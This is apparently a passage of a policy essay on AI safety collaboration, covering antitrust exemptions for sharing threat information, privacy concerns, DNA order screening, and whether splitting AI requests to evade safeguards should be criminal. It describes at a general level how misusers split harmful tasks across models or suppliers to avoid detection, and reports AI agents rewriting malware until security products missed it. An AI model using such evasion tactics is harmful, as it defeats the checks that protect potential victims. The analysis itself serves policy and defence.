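Agreements between competitors are rightly suspect under American antitrust law. Companies that jointly decide whom to serve could use safety as an excuse to shut out a rival or an awkward customer. But a cautious lawyer may therefore advise against even a harmless exchange of information. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance.

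Cybersecurity companies had the same worry about antitrust law a decade earlier. In April 2014 the two antitrust agencies said the law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the 2015 law made it far clearer what was legal, though it may not have changed much of what companies could legally do. The paper calls for the same for AI, and its writers had helped develop a proposal for it.

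Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced such a bill in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about listed dangers, including help with biological or cyber weapons and copying by entities tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a rival or customer sued, the company would have to prove that it had acted for that purpose and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served any other. Recipients would need internal controls on how their staff used the information.

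The bill's protection for sharing does not cover price-fixing or boycotts. Companies could probably warn one another about a customer, but agreeing with one another not to serve that customer might still be illegal. Ordinary fraud isn't on the bill's list of dangers, so a warning about the fake dating apps would probably not be protected.

Much of the opposition is to another provision of the same bill, which would let companies agree to delay or limit new models if they first notified the Department of Justice. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the industry's request for an exemption as a ruse. The administration is also critical of a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. One lawsuit alleges that companies made an agreement of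 that sort (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Those objections apply much less to warning a competitor that a specific network of accounts is stealing from both companies. Customers lose something when companies agree to delay products, but it's hard to see how a carefully handled warning would hurt an honest customer. Congress could pass the part on sharing without the part on delays.

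It may not need to do even that. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If so, new guidance from the agencies might be enough for simple warnings, though it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Johnson reported in October that another bipartisan bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on copying campaigns (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

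### The objection from privacy

The Schiff–Banks bill deals only with antitrust law. It would not override privacy laws or a company's promises to its customers, and it has no rule about removing personal details before sharing.

A report about a suspicious user may contain what the user typed. Someone who asks about poisons for a novel would not expect the question to reach other companies and a government agency. Sharing technical traces of an account network reveals much less than sharing conversations, and provides most of the information useful against resellers and copying campaigns. But when one person splits a harmful task between companies, the conversations may be the only evidence.

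In *Papers at the Front Door*, the writer Maureen Avis (2026) objects to the whole approach. Avis complains that Anthropic's programme combines an identity check on entry, monitoring afterwards, and a government role in the most powerful access. Avis also notes that investigators traced the suspected South Korean bank hacker without any register of AI users.

The bank case shows only that a careless attacker can be easy to find, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The worry that voluntary checks could become universal is more serious. Banks at first had to report large cash transactions, and they now record the identity of people making quite small ones.

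### Screening DNA orders

A person who has collected every answer they need about a dangerous virus still has to make it, which may involve ordering DNA from a commercial supplier. The customer sends a sequence, the string of letters that spells out a gene, and receives the physical molecule by post.

Suppliers that screen their orders use software to compare the requested DNA sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may well have one. Screening resembles the European rules on explosives more than the American limit on cold medicine, because it depends on who is buying what and hardly at all on the amount.

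Customers can divide DNA orders between suppliers so that no supplier sees the whole sequence. But a piece of DNA that is long enough to be distinctive still matches the dangerous gene it comes from, whoever orders it and whatever they say it is for. This makes it easier to recognize than a piece of a split AI task, such as a request for common computer code, which matches nothing in particular. Suppliers can catch more divided orders by checking shorter pieces, but this causes more false alarms because short pieces also occur in harmless organisms.

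A shared record of orders would help with the rest. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a way for DNA suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Suppliers would have to protect their customers' secrets, because a sequence can reveal a company's unreleased drug. Some screening software already works on encrypted sequences for this reason.

Tests of screening have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. This suggests that many suppliers either missed the match to the virus or didn't ask enough about the customer. But selling the pieces was legal, and the researchers belonged to a respectable institution, so the test does not show that a stranger would have done as well.

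A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in 2025 tested the software alone, without making any DNA. The programs missed many dangerous sequences that they had not been built to recognise. After updates, they caught about 97% of those the researchers thought most likely to work. Software makers can fix this kind of weakness once somebody reports it, but the remaining 3% would matter if a customer could keep trying without anyone telling the authorities.

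The rules are patchy. An American framework from 2024 told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader biotechnology law that would make checks compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it.

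When screening is voluntary, a customer whom one supplier refuses can look for another that doesn't check. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, which leaves the screening to the machine's maker. Screening would also do little to stop the virologists on the covert platform described earlier. Many of them probably work in real laboratories with real reasons to order viral DNA, so a supplier would have few grounds to refuse them.

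### Misuse with no physical step

Several kinds of misuse have a checkpoint outside the AI company, though it isn't always physical.

| Misuse | What the misuser still needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Making a biological weapon | DNA, other materials, laboratory skill | DNA and laboratory suppliers |
| Making a bomb | Precursors | Shops and online marketplaces |
| Building guided rockets | Parts and somewhere to test them | Exporters and customs officers |
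| Fraud | A payment from the victim | Banks and card companies |
| Copying a model | A lot of computing power for training | Cloud companies |
| Breaking into a network | Often nothing more than a connection | The victim |

Where such a checkpoint exists, it works even if the answers came from an open-weight model, or from ten accounts that nobody linked. Checks on the model and on the materials can therefore make up for each other's failures, as long as the same person can't easily get past both.

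Most hacking has no similar checkpoint. A ransom payment may pass through a company that could stop it, but by then the thief has the data. The last check before the harm is the victim's own security, and AI is making that less dependable. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

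Speed is also a problem. In another case in the same report, an attacker went from one stolen software credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A DNA supplier can hold an order for a day while someone makes a phone call, but a shared report about a hacker that arrives the next morning will often be too late for the first victim, even if it helps later ones.

### Making it a crime to split requests

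Congress could make it a crime to split AI requests to get around safeguards, as it did with cash deposits, but the offense would be harder to define.

Splitting a task can't itself be the offence, because coding agents do it on nearly every job. The law would have to depend on purpose, as the bank offence does. But while a bank customer knows the threshold is $10,000, AI providers don't publish the point at which their monitors react, and they change it often. A prosecutor could therefore rarely show that somebody meant to stay just below it, and would have to prove a vaguer aim, such as keeping the provider from recognising the task.

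That aim can be innocent. Suppose a researcher in van de Meer's position is blocked by mistake for the fourth time and splits the work into smaller questions to get it finished. Under a rule like the one for cash, the intent to avoid a safeguard would be enough to convict the researcher, even though nobody was harmed.

A fairer offence would also require an intention to cause serious harm or to help someone else cause it. But existing law covers many people with that intention, including Aldawsari, whom a jury convicted although he never built a bomb. A new offence might let police act somewhat earlier, and it might reach people who knowingly supply accounts for causing such harm. It would do little about attackers in countries that won't extradite them.

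Investigators would sometimes have good evidence of purpose. Someone who uses one model to divide a harmful task and pass the parts to another must describe the whole task to the first model, and that model's provider may have a record of the description. If the first model runs on the attacker's own computer, investigators would have to find the computer.

Providers' terms already forbid most of this. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from getting around rate limits or safety measures, and Anthropic's prohibit deliberately bypassing safeguards or returning under another account after a ban. OpenAI's policy for Daybreak members also forbids work with both defensive and offensive uses when it is done with malicious intent or without permission. A company can close an account on reasonable suspicion, without the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

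Breaking those terms is not automatically a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer system does not break the main federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Schiff–Banks bill counts "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to" copy a model as unauthorised access, but only to decide what companies may discuss with one another, and it creates no new offence.

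A duty to report, like the one banks have for suspicious deposits, might be more useful than the penalty, because AI providers now mostly decide for themselves what to report. Congress would have to limit the duty to cases that a person had reviewed, or false alarms would overwhelm the police.
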